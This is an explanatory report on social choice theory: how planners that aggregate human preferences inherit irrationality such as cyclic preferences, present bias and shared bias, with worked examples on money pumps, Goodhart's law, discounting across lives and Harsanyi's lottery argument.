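# How rules that aggregate human preferences inherit human irrationality

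## Planners, aggregation rules and kinds of irrationality

Social choice theory studies how a group can reach one decision from its members' differing votes, preferences or judgements. Welfare economics, a neighbouring field, studies how to rank policies by how much they benefit the people who live under them. Both fields use the idea of a social planner, a real or imagined decision maker who chooses for a whole population. A transport ministry choosing between a road and a railway is a rough real example. The planner cannot directly observe what is good for people and has to rely on what they prefer, choose or judge.

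Some of those preferences and judgements contradict one another, some reverse when the time to act arrives, and some rest on a mistake that nearly everybody makes. A planner who relies on them may inherit these faults along with the information. How much a fault affects the final decision depends on the fault and on the procedure for combining the preferences and judgements.

The standard theory mostly sets this problem aside. The framework of the economist Kenneth Arrow, which is still the usual one, assumes that every individual has complete and transitive preferences. This means that she can compare any two options, and that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Real people's preferences don't always meet these conditions, but when they do, inconsistency can only appear at the level of the group.

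### Two families of rule

An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's preferences, choices or judgements into one social ranking or choice. For a choice between two options, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines it as a function that assigns a decision to every possible combination of votes. Majority rule, the simplest case, counts each vote for the first option as 1 and each vote for the second as −1, then picks the first if the total is above zero and the second if it is below. A weighted majority rule multiplies each vote by a number before adding.

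Other rules in this family combine levels of well-being. A utilitarian planner adds up everyone's well-being, while a maximin planner considers only that of the worst-off person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* treats both as standard criteria for judging redistributive policy. Either planner assigns a number to each possible state of society and picks the state with the highest number.

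A planner that ranks options by adding up utilities cannot produce a cyclic ranking, because the totals are numbers and numbers have a consistent order. But a person's preferences can be cyclic. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any utilities that matched her preferences would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. Somebody therefore has to repair or overrule her preferences before the planner can add utilities, and the planner's consistent ranking depends partly on how that is done.

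*Aggregative principles of social justice*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes the second family of rules, in which the planner decides as though about to face the combined outcomes of everyone in the population. If a policy leaves two people healthy and one ill, the planner first merges the three outcomes into a single prospect for one person. In the version that the philosopher William MacAskill has popularised, this prospect is two healthy lives followed by an ill one. In the economist John Harsanyi's version, it is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of health. In the philosopher John Rawls's version, it is the position of someone who might turn out to be any of the three people and has no probabilities to go on. The planner then chooses what a self-interested person would choose when facing such prospects.

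Aggregative principles rely on a model of human choice, which describes what a person might choose in each situation. In symbols, let f assign a state of society to each option, let ζ turn a state of society into one person's prospect, and let Π pick out the options that a person might choose. The planner may then choose anything in Π(ζ∘f). *Aggregative principles approximate utilitarian principles*, a companion essay, contrasts this planner with a utilitarian one, who maximises a social utility function. Maximising would force the planner's choices into a consistent order, but aggregative principles include no such step. If Π describes real people, the planner can therefore inherit their inconsistencies.

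### Three faults

Preferences are cyclic, or intransitive, when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives an example in which each preference is sensible enough on its own. A coffee drinker has a sweet tooth, but prefers less sugar when she cannot taste the difference. She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and she prefers three because it is sweeter.

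The usual argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that someone with such preferences would accept one by one, only to end up where she started with less money. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the argument to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes in 1955, whose example was about academic posts. In the version in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each step up in rank lowers her salary by only $500. Yet she prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because she considers a $1,000 difference in salary large. A corrupt dean charges her $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant professorship, $20 more to swap that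 for the associate professorship, and another $20 to return to the full professorship, which leaves her with her original offer and $60 less.

A candidate who knows that the third offer is coming can work out that the second trade leads back to the full professorship with less money, so she keeps the assistant post instead. Foresight protects her from this sequence, but the dean can rearrange his offers. He first proposes that she pay $20 to keep the full professorship and end the discussion. If she refuses, he offers the associate post, again as a final deal. If she refuses that too, he offers the assistant post, and if she declines it, she keeps the full professorship for nothing.

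She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the assistant post because she prefers it to the full professorship. At the second offer, then, she is really choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and would take the associate post. So at the first offer she is choosing between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post, and she pays the $20. Because she looks ahead, she buys something she could have had free. The argument establishes a defect in the structure of her preferences; whether real people with cyclic preferences often lose money in this way is a separate, empirical question. A planner with cyclic preferences over public programmes has the same defect, and a series of ordinary proposals, each with some cost of switching, would be enough to cause similar losses, even without a corrupt dean.

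The second fault is time inconsistency, which means making a plan and later preferring to break it without having learned anything new. On Monday a worker decides to save a tenth of Friday's wages, but on Friday she would rather spend it. This would be a sensible change of plan if her boiler had broken down on Wednesday, but nothing has changed except the day. Present bias, the form of time inconsistency in which immediate rewards get extra weight, would account for her case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how awkwardly structured preferences can lead to a series of decisions that serve a person's own long-term concerns very badly. The worker may make the same plan every Monday and reach old age with no savings, which she would not have chosen on any Monday.

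A shared bias is an error that most people make in the same direction. For example, many people estimating how long it takes to drive to the city centre will forget to include the time it takes to park. Unlike the coffee drinker and the worker, they need not be inconsistent. Each person's estimate is coherent but too low, so no test of consistency would detect the error.

### What a rule can do with a fault

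A rule can pass a fault in individual choices on to the social decision in much the same form. An aggregative principle does this with cycles. If the model of human choice contains a cycle among three prospects, and three policies produce those prospects, the planner's choices among the policies also form a cycle. But a cycle over cups of coffee doesn't affect the planner's choices if the policies never amount to a choice between cups of coffee.

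A rule can also cancel a fault, as when one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. It can also create a fault that no individual had. The classic case is Condorcet's paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, although every voter's own preferences are transitive.

The social decision alone rarely shows whether a fault came from people's preferences or from the rule that combined them. A planner whose choices run in a circle may have copied the circle from people or produced it by counting their votes. These cases need different remedies, because better-informed or more careful voters would not remove a circle that comes from the counting. The same rule may also treat two faults in opposite ways. Averaging is the clearest example, and its effects can be calculated exactly.

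### When averaging removes error

Suppose each of n people estimates the driving time, and that their errors have a standard deviation of s minutes. Split each person's error into two parts. One part is common to everybody, perhaps because they all rely on the same out-of-date map, and the other is private. If the correlation between any two people's errors is r, the common part has variance rs² and the private part has variance (1−r)s². Averaging divides the variance of the private part by n and leaves the common part alone. The variance of the average is therefore

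s²(r + (1−r)/n).

With s = 10 and a thousand people whose errors are independent, the standard error of the average is about 0.3 minutes. With r = 0.2, a fairly mild correlation, it is about 4.5 minutes. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the standard error cannot fall below s√r, which is just under 4.5.

A bias is worse still. If everyone's estimate is also 5 minutes too low because of the parking, that 5 minutes stays in the average however many people there are. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is as follows.

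| Number of people | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.2 | Independent errors plus a shared bias of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Correlated error and shared bias are closely related. The old map misleads everyone by the same amount on this journey, so for this one question it has the same effect as a bias. It counts as correlated error only because its errors would go in different directions over many journeys.

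Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, express the information from a set of dependent sources as an equivalent, smaller number of independent ones. For example, a thousand people whose errors correlate at 0.2 provide about as much information as five people whose errors are independent.

It is harder to say how strong correlations are in practice. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 among experts in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, and concludes that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. But those figures measure agreement between the experts' opinions, and experts also agree when they are all correct. The r in the formula is the correlation between their errors, which can be measured only where someone later learns the right answer.

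Condorcet's jury theorem gives a similar result for votes on a question of fact. If 101 independent voters each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. In the second case the voters share a bias towards the wrong answer, and majority rule makes the group wrong much more often than any single voter.

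A shared bias can change a planner's decision only if it affects some options more than others. If the planner is comparing two roads into the city, and drivers on both have to park, the forgotten parking time makes both look faster by the same amount and the ranking is still correct. If the planner is comparing a road with a railway, the error favours the road. The size of the bias matters most for the options that look best.

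### Goodhart's law

The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 1975, Charles Goodhart originally remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, credit the later wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. In this report's terms, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once the measure is optimised.

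The law applies to planners because expressed preference is a proxy for their goal, which is what is good for people. Planners can observe what people say, buy or vote for. Some philosophers hold that a person's good simply is the satisfaction of her preferences. Even on that view, expressed preferences can differ from a person's good, since people can misreport their preferences or form them on false information. A planner who looks for the policy with the highest expressed support is optimising the proxy.

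Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy and a goal can diverge. In the mildest, the regressional variant, selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. The same happens to a planner who chooses policies by their measured benefits. If true benefits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, a policy that scores 30 points above average is on average only 24 points better than average. The planner gets less benefit than the score suggested but has still chosen well. Manheim and Garrabrant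 regard this variant as unavoidable with any imperfect measure.

In the extremal variant, optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A taste for sweetness is a fair guide to nourishment when people choose among fruits, but it becomes a poor one once manufacturers can add as much sugar as customers like. The causal variant arises when the planner's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal, for instance when advertising raises reported satisfaction with a hospital without changing the treatment. In the adversarial variant, other people break the link. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them to collect the money. Similarly, an interest group might coach its members to overstate their preferences in a public survey.

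How bad the damage gets depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how quickly larger gaps become rarer. If huge overestimates are much more common than huge benefits, an extremely high score is probably due to an overestimate.

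Their analysis assumed that the gap was independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption and consider two cases. In the first, the goal and the gap are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the gap. The measure is then almost useless for telling better from worse among the very highest scorers, but the goal still rises with the measure. They call this result benign. In the second, very large gaps are fairly common and tend to occur where the goal is low. Pushing the measure up then drives the goal down towards its minimum.

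For a planner, the second case describes a population that most overrates the things that serve it worst. A theorem cannot settle whether any real population is like that, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy-tailed measures are. They also point out that in real settings nobody observes either the goal or the gap. They suggest combining several measures of the same goal, which helps to the extent that the measures do not all err in the same direction.

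## A planner who chooses as if living every life

An aggregative planner copies the choices of a single person instead of maximising a score. Cleo Nardo worked out the mathematics of this idea in a 2024 series of essays that begins with *Aggregative principles of social justice*.

### The rule and its three versions

Suppose a government has to pick one of three pension schemes. The function f gives the social outcome of each scheme, and ζ merges that into a personal outcome for one person. Applying f and then ζ, written ζ∘f, therefore attaches one personal outcome to each scheme, and the planner may pick any scheme that the model of human choice, Π, allows from that menu:

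Ψ(f) = Π(ζ∘f).

Here Ψ(f) is the set of schemes open to the planner. It can contain several schemes, or none.

The versions differ only in ζ. MacAskill's sequence version joins three lives as p₁ ▹ p₂ ▹ p₃, usually in order of birth, with the planner's memory wiped between lives. Harsanyi's lottery version gives the planner an equal chance of living each life. Rawls's version has no probabilities. It depends only on which outcomes occur, so a society of a hundred rich people and one poor person gives the same prospect as a society of one rich person and a hundred poor people.

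Nardo takes the sequence version's name, "Live Every Life Once", from the economist Loren Fryxell. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill asks readers to imagine starting the sequence in Africa about 300,000 years ago. He then asks how much carbon dioxide they would want people to emit today, and how careful they would want people to be with dangerous technologies. The philosopher Roger Crisp traces the thought experiment to C. I. Lewis, whose *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* came out in 1946, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*. Frank Ramsey had used a similar device for a single person in 1926. He suggested that someone who believes a claim to degree m/n acts as she would if she had to repeat the action n times, with the claim true in m of them. On that view, the lottery and the sequence are closely related, since a one-in-n chance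 of living each life calls for the same choice as living all n.

MacAskill uses the sequence to make readers care about future generations, whereas Fryxell's aim was to measure well-being. *A Theory of Experienced Utility and Utilitarianism* (Fryxell, 2019) presents axioms for a person's preferences over experiences that unfold in time. Anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks experiences by adding up the intensity of her preference at each moment, U = ∫ i(t) dt, and only the unit of the scale is arbitrary. With one further ethical postulate, society's preferences must be utilitarian in these utilities. However, a planner who copies real people gets this result only to the extent that they satisfy the axioms.

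### When the planner agrees with a utilitarian

Nardo proves that an aggregative planner permits exactly the same options as a utilitarian one if three conditions hold. First, the person whom the planner copies must maximise some utility function over personal outcomes. Second, her utility for a merged outcome must be the sum of her utilities for the separate lives in the sequence version, their probability-weighted average in the lottery version, and the lowest of them in Rawls's version. Third, the utilitarian's social utility function must combine everyone's personal utilities in that same way.

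The proof uses the fact that u and v combine lives in the same way, so u(s) = v(ζ(s)) for every social outcome s. The person maximises v, so she might choose an option x only if v(ζ(f(x))), which equals u(f(x)), is as high as possible. The sequence planner therefore agrees with a total utilitarian, who adds up well-being, the lottery planner agrees with an average utilitarian, and the maximin planner agrees with Rawls's version.

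The condition on u only identifies which utilitarian to compare the planner with. The conditions on people matter more, and breaking each has a different effect. A person who maximises some v ranks outcomes consistently, and so does a planner who copies her, even if the person combines lives in a way no utilitarian would accept. Cycles can arise only if the person does not maximise anything.

Some failures to maximise are not faults. In a well-known thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man into its path. Pushing him improves the odds of survival in a lottery over everyone's fate. Nardo expects that most people would still refuse to commit murder, and that the planner would therefore refuse too. The model of human choice can represent this refusal because it includes each option itself as well as its consequences.

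People also fail to value a sequence of lives as a simple sum. Many would rather have a life that improves than one that declines, even if both contain the same moments. A planner who copied this taste might worsen the early lives to make the later ones look like progress, which would breach the Pareto principle. Someone who has read *Moby Dick* may prefer *Oliver Twist* to reading *Moby Dick* again, while someone who has been married for ten years may prefer the same husband to a new one. In a comment on *Population ethics and the value of variety*, Nardo presents such tastes as an advantage. If a person values a steady religious practice in her own life, the planner would prefer that Alice and Bob share a religion, so the principle can give weight to tradition and, in the same way, to diversity.

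But this advantage is doubtful. A second reading of *Moby Dick* is dull because the reader remembers the first. Bob isn't bored if he reads it after Alice, and in the sequence version nobody carries a memory from her life into his. The planner would be applying a sensible dislike of rereading even though the reason for it is absent.

Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, examines a similar problem within one life. Adding up the well-being in separate stretches of a life makes sense only if each stretch contributes the same amount whatever comes before and after it, a condition he calls personal independence. He could not think of a single stretch that satisfies it. For example, recalling a painful colonoscopy he had as a doctoral student still makes him double up in fear. An entire life may be the only unit that meets the condition, which would help the sequence version, since it joins whole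 lives and wipes the memory between them. But the person surveys the entire sequence before it starts, so she can still care about its shape.

Rawls's version requires the planner to be extremely pessimistic. If she might face either torture or a comfortable life and has no idea how likely each is, she must regard this as no better than certain torture, even though almost anyone would prefer the uncertain prospect.

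### How discounting becomes unequal treatment

Economists often assume that people discount their future at a constant rate. If the person does so at 1 per cent a year, her utility for a life p followed by a life q is

v(p ▹ q) = v(p) + v(q)/1.01^d,

where d is the length of p in years. Suppose that every life lasts 75 years. The fifth life begins after 300 years, and 1.01³⁰⁰ is about 20, so it counts for about 5 per cent as much as the first.

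| Life in the sequence | Starts after | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 years | 100% |
| Second | 75 years | 47% |
| Third | 150 years | 22% |
| Fourth | 225 years | 11% |
| Fifth | 300 years | 5% |
| Eleventh | 750 years | 0.06% |

These years are counted along the sequence and are mostly unrelated to calendar years. Two babies born a minute apart might live through the same events, yet the younger would count less than half as much as the older. *Aggregative principles of social justice* calls this the "tyranny of the earlier". Reversing the order would favour the latest-born instead.

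The rule can create this unfairness even when no individual is irrational. A person who discounts at a constant rate, unlike someone with present bias, never abandons a plan merely because time has passed. If she discounts her own old age, she is the only one who loses by it. Discounting becomes unfair only when the planner treats other people's lives as the later years of one long life, and so gives them less weight.

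Nardo nonetheless counts discounting in favour of the sequence version, because it softens what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Total utilitarianism ranks a large enough population with lives barely worth living above a much smaller population of very happy people. With the weights above, an endless sequence of identical lives is worth only 1.9 times as much as the first life alone, so no number of barely good lives can outweigh one excellent life.

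A serious drawback is that ten excellent lives have 99.9 per cent of the value of infinitely many, so the planner would be almost indifferent between a future with ten happy people and one with ten billion. This is close to the opposite of what MacAskill wanted from the thought experiment. A utilitarian who liked the compromise could get it by openly giving later lives less weight, but would then have to defend the weights.

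Discounting also undermines another advantage that Nardo claims. A person can dismiss a one-in-a-billion chance of torture, but a planner who lives every life in sequence is certain to live the tortured one, so Nardo expects her to refuse to sacrifice anyone for small benefits to others. If her preferences follow the discounting formula, that refusal mainly protects people near the start of the sequence. Agony in the eleventh life has 0.06 per cent of the weight of agony in the first, and a modest pleasure for the eldest could outweigh it. If she instead dreads torture at any distance, as she well might, the formula does not describe her, and the argument about the repugnant conclusion needs another basis.

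### How a cycle reaches the planner

The pension schemes show how the planner inherits a cycle. Scheme A lets everyone retire at 65 on £15,000 a year, scheme B at 66 on £15,600, and scheme C at 67 on £16,200. Suppose a person takes the larger pension when the retirement age is the same. Otherwise she ignores differences of less than £1,000 a year and prefers to retire earlier, but she would work two more years for an extra £1,200 a year. She prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A.

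Under scheme A, the lottery version gives her a lottery in which every ticket wins A, which is the same as getting A. The same holds for B and C. When the planner compares two schemes, ζ∘f is therefore the choice that the person would face in her own life, and the planner copies her answer. The planner thus prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is the same cycle as the person's. Rawls's version has the same result, because a set of possible outcomes that contains only A also amounts to A.

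If the government considers all three schemes at once, each one loses to another. A model of human choice that rules out any option when the person prefers another on the menu will rule out all three, leaving the planner with no permissible scheme. A model of what the person would do if she had to choose would return a scheme, perhaps the first one she saw.

Suppose that every reform costs £10 a year per pensioner in administration, and that the government starts with scheme A. A minister proposes C, which pays £16,190 after this cost. The extra £1,190 is enough to matter, so the planner agrees. Another minister then proposes B, which pays £15,580 after the cost of two reforms. Everyone would retire a year earlier and receive £610 less, a loss the person ignores, so the planner agrees again. A third minister proposes going back to A, and the planner agrees for the same reason. Everyone now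 retires at 65 on £14,970, £30 less than at the start. With ten million pensioners, the round trip has cost £300 million a year, and repeating it would add the same cost again.

The sequence version need not behave this way. If a thousand people live under scheme A, the merged outcome is that life lived a thousand times, so the cycle carries over only if the person's preferences over repeated lives are also cyclic. She might consider the lives one at a time, in which case £600 a year still seems negligible in each and the cycle remains. Or she might add up the totals. Moving from A to B then means working a thousand more years for pensions that are £600,000 a year higher in total, and she can no longer ignore the money. If she trades money for years at the rate that made her prefer C to A, she now prefers C to B and B to A, so her preferences no longer form a cycle.

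It is an open question how much a repeated life is worth. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) asks whether making the same conscious life happen N times is about N times as valuable as making it happen once, or only about equally valuable. Someone who thought repetition added nothing would compare repeated lives just as she compares single ones, so her preferences would be cyclic again. If people's preferences are cyclic only when they compare immensely long sequences, the sequence version can also give the planner cycles that nobody has in ordinary life.

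In every version, the planner inherits only cycles among outcomes that ζ can produce. The cycle carried over easily in the pension example because each scheme treated everyone alike. A real reform might affect only people born after 1970 and leave some of them richer and others poorer. The merged prospect in the lottery version is then a gamble over many different lives, and a person's cycle among three simple pensions doesn't determine how she ranks such gambles. If she ignored whatever two gambles had in common, the cycle would carry over to any reform that gave A, B or C to the same group and didn't affect anyone else. But ignoring common parts is an axiom of expected utility, and we can't assume she follows it when her cyclic preferences already violate another axiom, transitivity.

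### Options that no human would choose

The step that allows cycles also rules out some options. Suppose that a person would never torture an innocent, whatever she stood to gain or lose. The planner may choose only what she might choose from the menu ζ∘f, and she never chooses torture from any menu. The planner is therefore never permitted to choose torture, even if ζ merges people's lives badly. Likewise, if she might choose to do nothing no matter what the menu is, the planner is always permitted to do nothing.

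A planner who maximises a utility function has no such limits. For any option x, we can define u as 1 for the social outcome that x leads to and 0 for all others. Maximising this mis-specified u permits x, however horrible x is. A sensible u can also permit x in strange enough circumstances. As long as u ranks one outcome above another, we can imagine a situation where x leads to the better outcome and every other option leads to the worse one.

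The proofs are correct, but they show less than they seem to. A utilitarian can reply that if x is the only way to reach the better outcome, the planner ought to choose it. To answer this, Nardo has to say either that u is wrong or that some acts are wrong whatever their results. The comparison also allows u to be wrong to any degree while assuming that Π is accurate. If Π mistakenly included torture among the things a person might do, it would permit the planner to torture.

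Nardo defends Π as at least a matter of fact, which researchers could investigate with behavioural experiments or with a neural network trained on records of human choices, whereas specifying u requires value judgements. This is an advantage where the planner's choices resemble those in the records. But nobody has ever chosen between sequences of billions of lives, so the model would have to extrapolate to those choices.

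"Never" is also a very strict condition, because an option is always forbidden only if the person would refuse it on every conceivable menu, including those with enormous rewards and terrible threats. People have tortured innocents for money and out of fear. If Π lists everything typical people might do, it may rule out very little.

The result also doesn't protect against ordinary actions with terrible consequences. A person might add a chemical to the water supply if it prevented tooth decay, so adding it is not always forbidden. Suppose the chemical poisons people downstream, and ζ mistakenly leaves them out. The merged prospect then contains only healthy teeth, and the planner may add the chemical. A utilitarian whose u left out the same people would make the same mistake.

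A planner who is always permitted to do nothing doesn't face the extreme demands that critics of utilitarianism complain about. But if people are sometimes too passive to act even when their lives depend on it, the planner may also do nothing during an epidemic.

Human limits also restrict what the planner is required to do. In another of Nardo's examples, the planner has to submit a string of 1,000 binary digits. The result is excellent if the string encodes a proof of Goldbach's conjecture (an unproved claim about prime numbers), acceptable if the string is all zeros, and bad otherwise. If a proof of that length exists, a utilitarian planner must submit it, although finding it may be beyond any physically possible computer. A sensible person would submit the zeros, so the aggregative planner may do so too. Many utilitarians would say that their theory defines the best choice and was never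 meant as a method for finding it. On that reading, the example shows only that aggregative principles give more usable advice.

### Whether ordinary irrationality is mild enough

Nardo regards inherited irrationality as the most serious objection to aggregative principles, but suspects that the planner would still do well enough. People are inconsistent but mostly get by, and a planner who copied them should be about as hard to exploit as a typical person. Nardo is wary of correcting the model to resemble an idealised human, because a heavily corrected human may be as alien as the maximiser. Some critics argue that morality presumably does not require anyone to be irrational, so the planner should copy a rational person instead, which would remove much of the difference from utilitarianism.

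Nardo's suspicion has some merit. Few real policies give everyone exactly the same outcome, so a clean cycle like the one among the pensions should be uncommon. A utilitarian planner cannot simply avoid the problem either, because the utilities must come from people whose preferences may be cyclic.

But the model leaves out much of what protects ordinary people. Someone who has paid three times to end up where she began will probably notice, or a friend will tell her. Π responds only to the current menu, so unless the description of each outcome includes the history of earlier reforms, the planner will repeat the cycle and pay the same amount again. A planner is also a more attractive target than a private person. Hardly anyone would bother to work out a sequence of offers that extracts £30 from one pensioner, but it would be worth the effort for £300 million, and legislatures often let a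 few people decide which proposals come up and in what order.

Scale also makes things worse because a planner who copies a single model makes the same mistake for everyone. When millions of people make their own choices, their mistakes differ and some offset one another.

People also develop their competence through familiar choices, but the planner needs their judgement about prospects that nobody has faced. Read describes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people looking back on an experience largely ignore how long it lasted and judge it mainly by its most intense moment and its end. After a single medical procedure, this may lead them to choose poorly about whether to repeat it. In a sequence of lives, duration depends mostly on how many people there are. If people judged such a sequence in the same way, the planner would give great weight to the most extreme life and the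 last one, and little weight to whether the sequence also contained a thousand ordinary lives or a million.

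## A planner who chooses as if in a lottery over everyone's position

The lottery version of the aggregative principle relies on how people choose between risky prospects, as they do when they buy insurance or change jobs. It treats each policy as a ticket in a lottery with an equal chance of landing in anyone's position, so the planner's decisions depend on the attitude to risk of the person the planner copies.

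### Harsanyi's two arguments

Harsanyi (1953) argued in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* that a moral judgement about society is the choice someone would make without knowing whose position she would occupy. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, traces the argument's utilitarian conclusion to a further assumption, that rational people maximise expected utility. If a person is equally likely to occupy each of n positions, with utilities u₁ to uₙ, her expected utility is (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n, which is the society's average utility. When the population is fixed, maximising this average also maximises total utility.

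Harsanyi's other argument, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), does not use the imaginary lottery. Harsanyi assumes that each individual's ranking of prospects obeys expected utility theory, that society's ranking does too, and that society respects the Pareto principle. It follows that society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

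Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive this with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each has a scale that runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. An apple is worth a to Ann, and a strawberry is worth s to Bob. Suppose that heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts. Now suppose instead that heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Ann has the same chances either way, and so does Bob, so by the Pareto principle the two arrangements are equally good. Let x be society's utility when Ann has the apple and Bob has the strawberry, and let two coconuts count as 0. Expected utility then gives

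½x = ½wa + ½vs, and so x = wa + vs.

Here w is society's utility when Ann has a banana and Bob has a coconut, and v is society's utility when Ann has the coconut and Bob has the banana. Utilities add up because probabilities add up.

The theorem does not fix the weights w and v. Equal weights require a condition of impartiality and a way to compare Ann's scale with Bob's. Critics also doubt that the numbers measure well-being, since they come from people's attitudes to gambles. But if people do not maximise expected utility, both arguments fail before these objections arise.

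### Expected utility and the Allais choices

Expected utility theory adds two axioms, continuity and independence, to the completeness and transitivity that Arrow's framework already assumes. Continuity means that if the planner prefers A to B and B to C, she still prefers A to B when there is a small enough risk of getting C instead of A, and still prefers B to C when there is a small enough chance of getting A instead of C. Independence means that adding the same chance of a third prospect to both A and B does not change which she prefers.

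In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. In the usual version, the first choice is between one million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second.

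No utilities fit both answers. If winning nothing has utility 0, taking the certain million implies that 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5), and taking the chance of five million implies the opposite. The two choices differ only in the outcome of an 89 per cent chance that both options share, which is a million in one choice and nothing in the other. Under independence, this shared part is irrelevant. It matters a great deal to many people because it determines whether the safer option is completely safe.

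Rank-dependent utility, a theory that Quiggin introduced in 1982, allows for such answers. It gives a prospect with two possible outcomes the score

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the chance of the better outcome and r turns that chance into a weight. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of the better outcome counts as only a quarter, so the person is cautious. Suppose that five million is worth twice as much to her as one million. The certain million then scores 1 and the gamble 0.9901, but in the other choice the chance of five million scores 0.02 and the chance of one million only 0.0121. These are the answers that many people give.

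### A ranking for every attitude to risk

Harsanyi's conclusion no longer follows for someone like this, but the lottery planner can still copy her. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, prove that, with a fixed population, any individual ranking of prospects determines exactly one social ranking that satisfies three weak axioms:

- Anteriority: if everyone faces the same prospect under one policy as under another, the policies are equally good.
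- Reduction to Prospects: if two policies both guarantee that everyone will end up equally well off, society ranks them as an individual would rank the prospects that they give her.
- Two-Stage Anonymity: swapping people's positions makes no difference, even if the swap takes place only when a coin lands heads.

The proof can be illustrated with a policy that gives Ann 10 and Bob nothing. By Two-Stage Anonymity, tossing a coin to decide which of them gets the 10 is equally good. By Anteriority, so is tossing a coin to decide whether both get 10 or both get nothing, because each person still has an even chance of 10. Since Ann and Bob are certain to end up equal under this last policy, Reduction to Prospects implies that society ranks it as a person would rank an even chance of 10 for herself.

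In general, write Pᵢ(L) for the prospect that policy L gives to person i. Society ranks policies by how the individual ranks the pooled prospect

p(L) = (1/n) × [P₁(L) + … + Pₙ(L)],

which is Harsanyi's lottery ticket. So someone who accepts the three axioms must agree with the lottery planner, whether or not she likes the idea of imagining herself in other people's places. To avoid inheriting an unwelcome attitude to risk, she has to reject an axiom or correct the individual ranking first, as Harsanyi wanted to do with his "true preferences".

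The first two steps are both open to objection. Tossing a coin for the 10 seems fairer than giving it to Ann, and some people would rather see Ann and Bob share the same fate than see one rich and the other poor, but the axioms don't allow for either concern.

McCarthy and colleagues also show that the social ranking satisfies completeness, continuity or independence exactly when the individual ranking does. This is partly because the social ranking matches the individual one among policies that guarantee equality, so any gap or inconsistency in the individual ranking must also appear in the social ranking.

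The theorem assumes that both rankings are transitive, so it does not cover cyclic preferences. The proof needs this assumption because it moves from one equally good policy to another and then compares the last of them. A planner can still apply the pooling formula to someone with cyclic preferences, as in the pension example, but the three axioms no longer justify doing so. If the individual's preferences are transitive, the planner's are too, whereas majority voting can produce a cycle even when every voter's preferences are transitive.

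### When the person cannot decide

In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) describe someone who wants fame, love and money. She cannot rank one unit of fame against one unit of love, although she prefers two units of either to one of the other. Money matters to her only as a tie-breaker. Her preferences are therefore incomplete and also violate continuity.

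A planner who copied her could not choose between a policy that gave everyone a unit of fame and one that gave everyone a unit of love. The planner also would not make a whole nation rich if even one person lost any fame as a result. But pooling everyone's prospects sometimes removes the indecision. Suppose one policy gives fame to Ann and love to Bob, and another does the reverse. Neither Ann nor Bob can say which is better for them, but the pooled prospects are identical, so the planner regards the policies as equally good.

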